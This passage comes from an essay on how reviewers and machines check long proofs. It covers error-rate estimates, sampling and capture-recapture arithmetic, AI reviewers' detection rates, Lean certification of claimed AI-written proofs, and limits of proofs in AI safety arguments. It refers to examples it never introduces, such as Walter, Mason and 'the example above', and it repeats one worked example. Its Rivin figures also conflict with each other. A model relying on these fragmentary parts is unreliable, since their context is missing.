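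Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of Math Reviews, remarked that proofs are wrong "half the time". *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) repeats the remark but gives no data for it. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) collects significant errors by leading mathematicians, some of which went unnoticed for many years. This collection can't be used to estimate an error rate because it doesn't count the papers without errors.

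For *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) had an AI system check tens of thousands of mathematics papers. It flagged errors in 11.4% of the papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% of those on numerical analysis and 6.1% of those on category theory. This is weak evidence, because Rivin reports no systematic human check of the flags and elsewhere gives the rate for category theory as 0%. The system also flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, and in four of those cases the verdict was that the system's own attempt at the proof was wrong too.

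If Axiom's 34 deviations all came from different papers, they would affect about 7% of the classification's roughly 500 papers. That is close to Rivin's figures, but the match may well be a coincidence because the two projects counted very different things.

Better data exist for FrontierMath, a set of 350 hard problems that the research organization Epoch AI uses to test AI models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) summarizes Epoch's review of the set. An AI-assisted check flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had also reviewed the problems, Epoch revised 135 and removed 12, or 42% of the set in total. This rate doesn't carry over to proofs, because these are problems with answers, not research papers. But it shows that many errors can remain in mathematics that people have been using since 2024.

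### Many steps, each almost certainly right

Suppose that each step of a proof has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. FormaTheoria's proof of the Bender–Suzuki theorem uses 30,298 of the project's definitions and theorems. If we count each of these as one step, the chance that a proof of this size has no wrong step is

0.9999³⁰²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The chance of error per step would have to be below about 1 in 590,000 to give a 95% chance that every step is right. This shows how reliable people would have to be to get an argument of this size right without a machine. Lean checked this particular proof, so we don't need the calculation to judge whether it is correct.

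Nie and colleagues count 186,187 places in the same proof where one step uses another, about six per step. If each use had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mismatch, such as a missing hypothesis, we would expect about 19 mismatches, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 100 million. A reviewer who reads every lemma but never compares it with the places that cite it therefore leaves most of the places where an error could occur unchecked.

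### Checking a random sample

Suppose a reviewer picks 300 steps at random and finds no errors. If 1% of the steps were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the steps are wrong. In a proof with 100,000 steps, there could still be up to about 1,000 errors.

If a reviewer checks a random sample of n steps and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 10 errors in a proof of 100,000 steps, the reviewer would have to check 30,000 steps and find no errors. If the proof has exactly one error, a sample of 300 steps has only a 0.3% chance of including it.

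So a reviewer can use random sampling to judge whether a manuscript was written carelessly, but not whether a long proof is correct. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every wrong step in the sample.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

To find out how many errors a reviewer misses, one can plant known errors in a copy of the text and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors and also reports 12 real ones, the estimated number of real errors is 12/0.6 = 20.

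Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, did this with an AI checker based on GPT-5. They planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that they had co-authored, and the checker found 60% of them. They then ran it on 2,500 published papers about AI, where it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. People reviewed 316 flags and confirmed 83.2%. Together these figures give an estimate of

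4.66 × 0.832/0.60 ≈ 6.5

real mistakes per paper, most of them minor. The estimate assumes that the real mistakes are as easy to find as the planted ones. It also assumes that the checker's flags are equally reliable in all papers, although people reviewed only papers in which it had flagged something potentially substantive.

The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches depends heavily on which errors are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was so basic that it could no longer separate one AI model from another. He then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important sentences instead of changing them, and the best system caught 71 while the worst caught 30. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers 74 papers from eight subjects, including mathematics, and Litvak reports that its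 best setup found 71.6% of the planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also audited 40 of the planted errors by hand, which is a sensible precaution because a change to a proof may turn out to be harmless.

A measured detection rate can correct the earlier estimates. If the reviewer of the 300 steps catches 60% of errors, the limit on the error rate rises from about 1% to about 1.7%. If the same reviewer reads all 1,221 pages of the example above and finds nothing, the expected number of remaining defects falls from 2.8 to 2.8 × 0.4 ≈ 1.1, and the chance that no defects remain rises from 6% to about 33%. If a second, equally good reader also finds nothing, that chance rises to about 64%, provided the second reader is no more likely than usual to miss what the first one missed.

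### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate the number of errors without planting any. Suppose A finds 20 errors, B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 errors, so B's detection rate seems to be about one half. B's 15 errors should then be about half of the total:

20 × 15/10 = 30.

Suppose two people check a proof independently. One finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second checker found half of the first checker's errors, so those 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 30. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

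The method assumes that reviewer B is just as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. This is usually false, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. Suppose a proof has 20 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 16 easy errors and 2 hard ones, and about 13 errors are on both lists. The estimate is then 18 × 18/13 ≈ 25. The reviewers have found 23 different errors, so they conclude that 2 remain, but 17 do. Errors that neither reviewer could find don't affect the estimate.

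AI reviewers miss many of the same errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces MathErrataBench, a test in which models look for 717 known problems in 200 mathematics preprints, most of them in numerical analysis. Most of the problems come from corrections that authors made in later versions. Seventy-two of the problems escaped all 11 models tested. If the models had missed problems independently, we could multiply their miss rates together, and we would expect fewer than one problem to escape them all.

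A second reviewer is still worth having if it is a different model. Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best system alone. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

### How well reviewers do

Some of the newest tests use real mathematical errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used 109 errors that mathematicians later disclosed in 100 of their own papers, and 24 errors that human experts found in AI-written proofs. In their method, a model rewrites a proof as blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checks each block separately.

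| Reviewer | Errors to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 checker (Bianchi and colleagues) | 90 planted in AI papers | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, the best of 11 systems (Litvak) | 100 planted in psychology papers | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs combined (Barkallah and colleagues) | 109 disclosed by authors of mathematics papers | About 60% |
| GPT-5.5, reading the proof as written (Barkallah and colleagues) | 24 found by experts in AI-written proofs | 54% |
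| GPT-5.5, checking block by block (Barkallah and colleagues) | The same 24 | 66%, or 71% with repeated runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (*K2-Horizon*) | 717 in mathematics preprints | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra (*K2-Horizon*) | The same 717 | 77% |

GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious errors in the set, but it found every known problem in only 46% of the papers, which is the more relevant number for a proof. It also reported about 15 problems per paper, against 2 to 7 for the other models, and the test had no penalty for false alarms. A person would have to check every report. In Barkallah and colleagues' test on AI-written proofs, about three quarters of GPT-5.5's reports matched an error the experts had found.

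*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested how well models write and check proofs in advanced mathematics. It found that models good at one were not always good at the other, and that all of them missed critical errors.

There is less data on human reviewers. The 24 errors come from *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a test in which about 30 experts refereed 39 AI-written solutions to research problems, with two or three experts reading each solution. The test graded only the solutions, so it gives no detection rate for human referees. But the referees' reports are public, so somebody could count the errors that two referees of the same solution both found and use the two-reviewer method to estimate how many they missed.

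Reviewers shouldn't average rates from different tests. Even within First Proof, the problems and the scoring changed between the second batch and the third, which came out in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches.

### How many errors are fatal?

None of Axiom's 34 deviations turned out to be fatal to the classification. If a share q of such defects are fatal, the chance of seeing none among 34 is (1 − q)³⁴, which falls to 5% when q is about 8.4%. The 3/n shortcut gives 8.8%. So the fatal share is below about 8 to 9% with 95% confidence, provided the 34 cases are independent and comparable to the defects in the proof under review.

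This is a weak limit. If 8.4% of defects were fatal, a 1,221-page work with 2.8 expected defects would have about a 21% chance of at least one fatal error, and another proof as long as the classification would have a 94% chance. The true share may be far lower, but 34 cases are too few to show that. The limit is also too low for proofs in general, since completed formalizations are a biased sample.

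MathErrataBench rates 47 of its 717 problems, or 6.6%, as serious, meaning that a full repair would need an essentially new proof or a major loss in what the paper shows, or that the benchmark's creators knew of no repair. A serious problem in one lemma doesn't have to be fatal to the main theorem, and Walter's mistake wasn't. But some errors do affect the main result. Barkallah and colleagues quote an author who withdrew the proof of a lemma and no longer knew whether the paper's main result was true.

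Reviewers also disagree about severity. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, people rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive and the AI checker rated 76 that way, but only 62 were on both lists. For borderline cases, Abouzaid and colleagues told their referees to count an error as minor if they were so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. This test also works well for long proofs because it identifies the repairs that need another review.

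### Where to spend limited time

Errors aren't spread evenly, so a reviewer who chooses which steps to check can do much better than one who samples at random. Abouzaid and colleagues' referees often found meticulous detail in the routine parts of AI-written solutions but too little in the hardest steps, where a key claim was sometimes just called standard or cited to a paper that didn't contain it.

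Suppose 5% of a proof's steps are hard, a tenth of the hard steps are wrong, and all the routine steps are right. If a reviewer checks 300 random steps, there is about a 78% chance that at least one of them is wrong. Checking 30 hard steps instead raises the chance to 96%. The reviewer has to know which steps are hard, but an expert can often guess.

A reviewer should also ask how much depends on each result. A false lemma can break a proof even if only one later argument uses it, but an error in a widely used result is usually harder to repair. In FormaTheoria's proof, 6,016 definitions and theorems directly use the definition of a class function (a function on a group that takes the same value on conjugate elements). If that definition were wrong, somebody might have to recheck all 6,016.

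The classification uses the quasithin theorem only once but depends on it entirely, and later readers do little checking of a result with so few uses. Scarce checking time is therefore best spent on results that the main theorem can't do without and that few people have had reason to reread.

None of this helps find a missing case if the reviewer looks only at the written pages. In 1983, a reviewer could have checked 300 random steps from the published papers on the classification, found every one correct, and still missed the gap, because the unfinished quasithin argument wasn't in those papers. A larger sample wouldn't have helped. AI reviewers also seem to be weak at finding omissions, since the seven planted errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were deletions. A reviewer has to look for missing cases in a list of the cases.

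## Whether community checking works for AI-written proofs

Someone who has to judge a long AI-written proof might argue from the example of the classification:

1. Mathematicians were right to trust the classification because their community had checked it.
2. The same community can check a long AI-written proof in the same way.
3. So a long AI-written proof can earn the same trust.

The opening premise is only partly true. Mathematicians were right about the list of groups and about being able to repair the gaps people found. But the proof was incomplete when they announced it, and Walter's mistake and the false lemma in the quasithin volumes remained until Axiom formalized the proof. Community checking justified believing that the theorem was probably true and its errors probably repairable, and we can't expect it to justify more than that for an AI-written proof.

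Community checking may work less well for AI-written proofs than it did for the classification, because the group theorists had several advantages. Reviewers could question the authors and already knew most of the methods. Many authors worked on the proof and could catch each other's mistakes. Later papers reused their results for decades, and until about 1976 readers roughly kept up with new work.

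### Proof as a social process

The classic account of community checking is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a 1979 article by the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians become confident in a theorem as colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it, generalize it and use the result elsewhere, and not from the written proof alone. They were criticizing the project of formally proving computer programs correct. Such proofs are long and dull, so nobody would read or discuss them, and they concluded that people could never have the same confidence in these proofs.

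Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, replied in a letter later that year that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that voting doesn't settle the question. Thirty years later, in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan agreed that proving theorems is a social activity, but thought that formal verification could support it.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people wouldn't read very long formal proofs. They seem to have been wrong that this would keep people from trusting them, because people can check the statement and the proof checker instead, and both are far smaller than the proof. Their argument applies better to a 1,000-page AI-written proof in ordinary prose, because it is also too long and dull to attract readers and no proof checker has verified it.

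### How people checked the AI proofs of autumn 2026

| Result | What came out | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | A Lean proof and a manuscript | Mainly with Lean; few people can follow the manuscript |
| OpenAI's October release | 722 papers, about 45% with some Lean code | With Lean for some results, by reading for others |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | A paper by two experts, from a model's proof | The experts simplified and strengthened the proof |
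| Riemann hypothesis | Lean code and a four-page note | Dozens of people built the code and ran several kernels |
| VP ≠ VNP | AI-written proofs from two companies | With Lean, for both proofs |

OpenAI announced on September 8 that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that solutions of the equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that there now seems to be little doubt about the result, although the prose proof is mostly incomprehensible. People trust the result because of the Lean proof, which Bastounis and colleagues showed doesn't correspond to the prose.

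The October release was much broader. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 families of results and warned that those without a formal proof might contain errors. According to Buzzard on the Xena blog, three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. About 400 of the 722 papers have no Lean code, but we can't estimate their error rate from the three retractions without knowing how many of them somebody has read closely.

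The number of failed attempts also matters. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, around 3,600 attempts produced nothing that OpenAI published. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of such attempts end in a wrong proof that looks right and passes the company's own checks. The release would then contain about 36 false results, or roughly one family in ten. A careful reader of a single paper can't see this risk, because it depends on how OpenAI chose what to publish.

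People checked the 3SUM proof in the way De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had described. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the shortest-paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. An internal Anthropic model found algorithms for both that were slightly faster than computer scientists had thought possible. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof and published it under their own names in October as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. People can hardly simplify an argument without understanding it, so their work is better evidence that the proof is correct than a referee's report would be.

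VP ≠ VNP concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas defined on a square table of numbers that look almost the same. The theorem states that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on November 23, both with Lean versions. If the companies' models worked independently, the second proof is also a check on the first.

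### One day's work on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

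A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof against Buzzard's four questions. The question about the statement, which takes so much work to answer for the classification, was easy here because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted before there was a proof. Volunteers put this statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

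*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the other checks. All 175,187 files of the code compiled. The independent kernel nanoda accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had written the proof. Dozens of other people built the code themselves and got the same export file, so the result doesn't depend on his run alone.

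The file is 61.6 gigabytes, and Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory for the full comparison. At the same size per declaration, the classification's file would be about 86 gigabytes, three times the estimate from Höhn's smaller export. A large rented server could still handle that.

Alpöge's code includes a theorem that states the generalized Riemann hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of close relatives of the zeta function. Sutherland's run of con-leche confirmed this theorem's statement too. News reports often say that Alpöge proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but 科学网's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) rightly warns that the certificate doesn't extend to the hypothesis in its full generality.

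### Who can answer for the proof?

Authors know things that are not in the text, such as which step worried them and which case they put off. Mason could have told a reviewer that his manuscript was unfinished.

Some AI-assisted proofs also have an author who can answer reviewers' questions. In a September 8 post, Tao (2026) describes how Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of a proof about fluid equations over the phone. Buckmaster and Alpöge had found the proof with a lot of help from AI, but had spent weeks reworking it themselves.

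OpenAI's October papers have no named authors. The mathematician Henry Wilton objects to this in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He also objects that OpenAI did not submit the papers to journals or explain how it chose the problems.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expects it will help that mathematicians can at least talk to a human author, Alpöge. But Alpöge admitted that he was releasing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He can explain how he directed Claude, and probably the general strategy, but perhaps not why a particular lemma holds.

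Reviewers can also question the model, but it will usually answer at length, and somebody then has to check that mathematics too. The model's logs may be more useful. FormaTheoria's logs recorded where its agents got stuck and what they changed, in more detail than most people remember about their own proofs. A reviewer of an AI-written proof could reasonably ask for the logs, especially for any subproblem the model tried and then dropped.

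### Methods that reviewers already know

Reviewers can judge a familiar method much faster than a new one, and many AI proofs have used familiar methods. One of OpenAI's October results is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which confines the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function to a narrower strip around the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of the ideas came from Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who were among the people who then worked through the proof and were about as well qualified to do so as anyone.

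Roman Sauer similarly recognized one of his own tricks in two of the other papers, which give OpenAI's solutions to very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems.

It is harder to find readers for the Riemann proof. Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, wrote that it contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years, in every branch. Each part may be familiar to somebody, so specialists could divide the reading as the group theorists did. But in the classification, specialists wrote most of the papers in their own area and often knew the people who would use their results. Specialists reading the Riemann proof would also have to work out how the rest of it depends on their part.

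### A single author for every paper

About a hundred people wrote the classification, while one model wrote all of OpenAI's 722 papers. Having a single author doesn't necessarily make errors more likely. Suppose one author in a hundred has a false belief that causes an error in everything they write. If a hundred different authors write one part of a proof each, there is a 63% chance that at least one part is wrong. If one author writes all hundred parts, the chance is only 1%, but every part will be wrong if that author has the false belief.

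Having many authors helps because they catch each other's errors. A group theorist who used a colleague's lemma might notice that it contradicted something they knew, but a model that uses its own lemma may miss an error for the same reason it made the error. The same problem arises when the model reviews its own proof. *K2-Horizon* found that even different models miss many of the same errors.

One sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers. Either the papers shared an argument or the model made the same mistake more than once, so they were not three independent pieces of work. Someone who finds a repeated error in one paper knows what to look for in others, so the retractions should have prompted a search for the same mistake in the roughly 400 papers without Lean code.

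### Years of reuse

In the classification, papers that borrowed a proof's methods tested the proof much better than papers that only cited its final theorem. AI-written proofs can be tested this way too, if people understand them well enough to borrow their methods. Avigad and colleagues give two examples, both of which other mathematicians built on: OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture in geometry and Anthropic's work on the density of zeros of the zeta function.

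They describe most of the write-ups in the October release as impenetrable. People may cite these papers for their theorems, but will probably not adapt their arguments. A false lemma could then go unnoticed for a long time, as Walter's did. AI systems could reuse the methods much faster than people, and might find errors that way. But if they build on a false lemma without noticing, they will produce more false results just as quickly.

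### Keeping pace with the output

The preprints that overwhelmed the group theorists arrived over several years, whereas OpenAI released 722 papers in one day. Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, expected that checking the proofs would take months.

Suppose each of the 400 or so papers without Lean code needs two readers for two weeks each. That comes to about 1,600 weeks of work, or four months for 100 specialists working full time. Mathematicians could manage this once, but not every few months.

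A single very long proof is harder still to check. Alpöge first said that Claude's prose version of the Riemann proof was more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as 60,000 pages. At that length, a person reading five pages every working day would need almost 50 years to finish it.

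AI reviewers can keep up, but they miss a substantial share of known errors, so they can't replace the specialists.

### A thousand-page proof written by hand

The Riemann announcement happened to allow a comparison of the two ways of checking. On the same day, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted that a human proof of only a thousand pages had been under review for months and was holding up. The proof was Alessandro Masullo's *The Music of the Primes*, a 940-page draft on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI.

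According to 凤凰网's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), Masullo had worked on the draft for about twelve years, starting as a student of Brian Conrad at Stanford, and Conrad had been reading it closely for months. Conrad and Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, had planned to invite Masullo to Stanford for a year and to announce the result only after enough experts had checked it. Alpöge's announcement led Vakil to publish the draft early.

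About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). One key calculation may be wrong, and another step doesn't follow. The part that should derive the final conclusion contains only placeholder text, and the central theorem isn't there yet.

It would be unfair to call Masullo's draft a failed proof, because he said he knew it had many errors and wasn't ready to circulate, and he is now revising it heavily. But the draft had nearly every advantage on the list, including an author who could answer questions and an excellent reader who knew the subject. After months of checking, outsiders still could not tell whether the theorem was proved, whereas they could tell within a day for Alpöge's proof, even though nobody had read it.

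A reviewer can also find the missing conclusion without knowing any number theory, by looking for the page where the main theorem is proved.

### What institutions have tried

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

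The video makes sure somebody can answer for the paper. The limit is meant to protect the reviewers, but it may not be enough. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and in November the public list for 2027 had 1,665. A video also tests understanding more than correctness. Walter, for example, could surely have explained his 1986 proof very well, including the step that was wrong.

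The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. 科学网 reports that the institute requires formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance before it considers a prize. Two years is long enough for experts to find an error in a famous proof they are eager to read, but it would not have been enough for the lemma that SL(2, 5) refutes, which was in print for 22 years.

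Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) reports that an advisory group of senior mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, and to help pay for people to understand the results the companies release. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, comparable to the credit mathematicians used to get for proving it. If universities adopted this, more specialists would have a reason to read AI-written proofs closely.

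Avigad and colleagues want nearly all of mathematics to be formalized eventually, but they don't want it done as quickly as possible. They propose building a comprehensive, high-quality library, with AI systems checking their work against Lean as they write it. As a warning, they cite a project to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions. A company called Math, Inc. overtook the project with AI-generated code, and the original team found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than starting again.

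### Does a checked proof settle the matter?

The Lean and Mathlib communities consider the Riemann proof correct and think its ideas can be explained later. Aaronson also expects the proof to hold up, because he considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, deny that such a proof solves a problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which people can understand and use. In their view, a solution must be both, so OpenAI has given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution.

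Avigad and colleagues similarly write that "a formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it", and they doubt that Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem will have much lasting value. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, points out that the people who found an elliptic curve of rank 29 could explain the geometry behind it. The later curves of rank 30 and 31 came only as equations, and he thinks mathematicians learned nothing from them.

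How much is lost when a proof is opaque depends on why people wanted the theorem. In a post from five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids well and would gain little from a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians hoped that the search for a proof would produce new ideas, and an opaque solution could spoil the problem as a source of them. But anyone whose theorem depends on the Riemann hypothesis can now drop that assumption, whether or not anyone can explain the proof.

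Much of this dispute is about what mathematics is for, and a reviewer doesn't have to resolve it. A checked proof of the right statement is enough to establish that a theorem is true. Understanding the subject is a poor substitute for such a proof, since the group theorists of 1983 understood theirs deeply and still believed that an unfinished proof was complete.

Few people doubted the classification in 2026, but formalizing it exposed a false lemma in the only known proof of the quasithin case. Avigad and colleagues therefore also go too far when they suggest that formalizing a theorem nobody seriously doubts is valuable only for reasons other than checking correctness.

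Even after Lean has checked a proof, people have to understand the subject to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. They also need to understand the argument if they want to prove a slightly different theorem, because Lean's check covers only the original statement.

### In what order to check a 1,000-page AI proof

If the proof comes with Lean code, experts' time is the scarcest resource, so the machine checks should come before any long reading.

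| Step | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the main theorem in the paper with the headline statement in the code | If the code states a weaker result, treat the main theorem as having no formal version |
| 2 | Build the code in a sandbox and print its axioms and the complete statement | Return the code if the build fails, or if the list includes a placeholder or an axiom that nobody can justify |
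| 3 | Recheck the exported proof with at least two current kernels by different developers | If one rejects the proof, stop until somebody explains why; if one declines to process it, use another |
| 4 | Read every definition in the statement that doesn't come from a well-tested library | Stop at a definition that changes the theorem; finish when two readers, including a specialist in the subject, accept them all |
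| 5 | Accept the theorem | Read the 1,000 pages only to learn or reuse the method |

According to Lean's language reference, a check mark in the editor guards against unfinished proofs and honest mistakes in the current theorem, but it relies on trust in the people who wrote the imported files. Steps 2 and 3 are therefore still needed.

Step 4 was nearly free for the Riemann hypothesis, but for the classification it's the main job still left to do.

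If a proof has no formal version, reviewers should check its structure first, because they can find a missing case there before anyone spends months on the details.

| Step | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for a person who will answer questions, an outline of how the parts give the theorem, and lists of all cases and cited results | Return the proof if nobody can provide these |
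| 2 | Find the finished argument for each case, and check that each cited result is in print, has matching hypotheses and doesn't depend on the theorem itself | At the first case without an argument, call the proof unfinished |
| 3 | Try the general lemmas on the smallest examples and on those that the definitions exclude | After a counterexample, stop reading everything that uses the lemma until the author repairs it |
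| 4 | Run at least two different AI models on the whole text, and plant errors to see how many they miss | Return the proof if people confirm a serious error; go on when a new run finds no more |
| 5 | Have two experts separately read the hardest steps and the places where one part relies on another | Return the proof if they find a serious error that the author can't repair; otherwise stop after two readings |
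| 6 | Formalize the proof | Until that succeeds, call the theorem provisional and say so when citing it |

By the same arithmetic as for the quasithin volumes, stopping after two expert readings would leave roughly a 30% chance that at least one noteworthy defect remained, even if both experts read all 1,000 pages and each caught 60% of such defects. A third reader would lower that chance to about 14%, if the three missed defects independently, but would need most of another year at five pages a day.

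Formalizing the proof would probably be a better use of that year. At 3,000 lines a page, the formalization would be about three million lines of Lean, less than a quarter of what Claude wrote in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem. The work could take much longer in a subject for which Mathlib lacks the basic definitions. The agents may also get stuck. An expert should then read the passage where they stopped, because the text itself may be wrong, as the definition of type I subgroups was.

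## Applying the lesson to mathematical arguments about AI safety

A safety-relevant derivation is a long argument that an AI system will not cause some particular harm. Three kinds of derivation need different checks.

- **A theorem about a formal model.** Somebody describes the system, and perhaps its surroundings, in mathematics and proves something about that description.
- **A proved bound on a trained network.** The theorem is about the actual network, with its actual weights, and limits how often it goes wrong on specified inputs.
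- **A written safety case.** This is an argument in prose that combines mathematics with test results, records of incidents and expert judgement.

A proof checker can check all of a theorem about a formal model and most of a bound on a network, but only the mathematical parts of a safety case, which may be a small share of the whole.

Theorems about formal models depend heavily on their definitions. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that safety, trust and human-level ability are incompatible under its strict definitions of all three. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, so a system that silently deletes somebody's files counts as safe. The theorem can therefore be correct without answering a worried user's question about safety.

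### A correct proof about a wrong model

Suppose Lean has checked a proof that a system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, provided that a model M describes the world correctly. M might specify who can give the system instructions, which computers it can reach and how people react to its output. Suppose also that M has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, and that a disaster would then have a 10% chance. The overall risk is at most

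0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the proved figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term, which the proof doesn't address.

How much the proof changes the overall risk depends on what people believed before they had it.

| Chance of disaster if M is right, before the proof | Overall risk before the proof | Overall risk after the proof |
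|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 20 | 5.05% | 0.10% |

If experts already thought a disaster unlikely under M, the proof barely changes the overall risk estimate. It helps a lot only if the main worry was the reasoning inside the model. Tightening the bound from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change the overall risk, but cutting the chance that M is wrong from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it about tenfold.

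The 10% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the chance of disaster when M is wrong were only one in a thousand, the overall risk would still be about eleven times the proved bound.

The formula behind this calculation comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which discusses risk estimates in general. The paper answers the objection that a mistake in the model could just as well mean the true risk is lower. An extremely low estimate has hardly any room to fall, so allowing for mistakes nearly always raises it.

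The same problem has come up in physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the argument behind that figure is far larger, so a reader learns little from the exact number.

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the background theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculation. A proof checker mainly removes mistakes in the calculation. They consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation, and at that rate a derivation with 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one mistake. Machine checking is therefore worthwhile for a long derivation, but most of the doubt that remains afterward is about the theory and the model.

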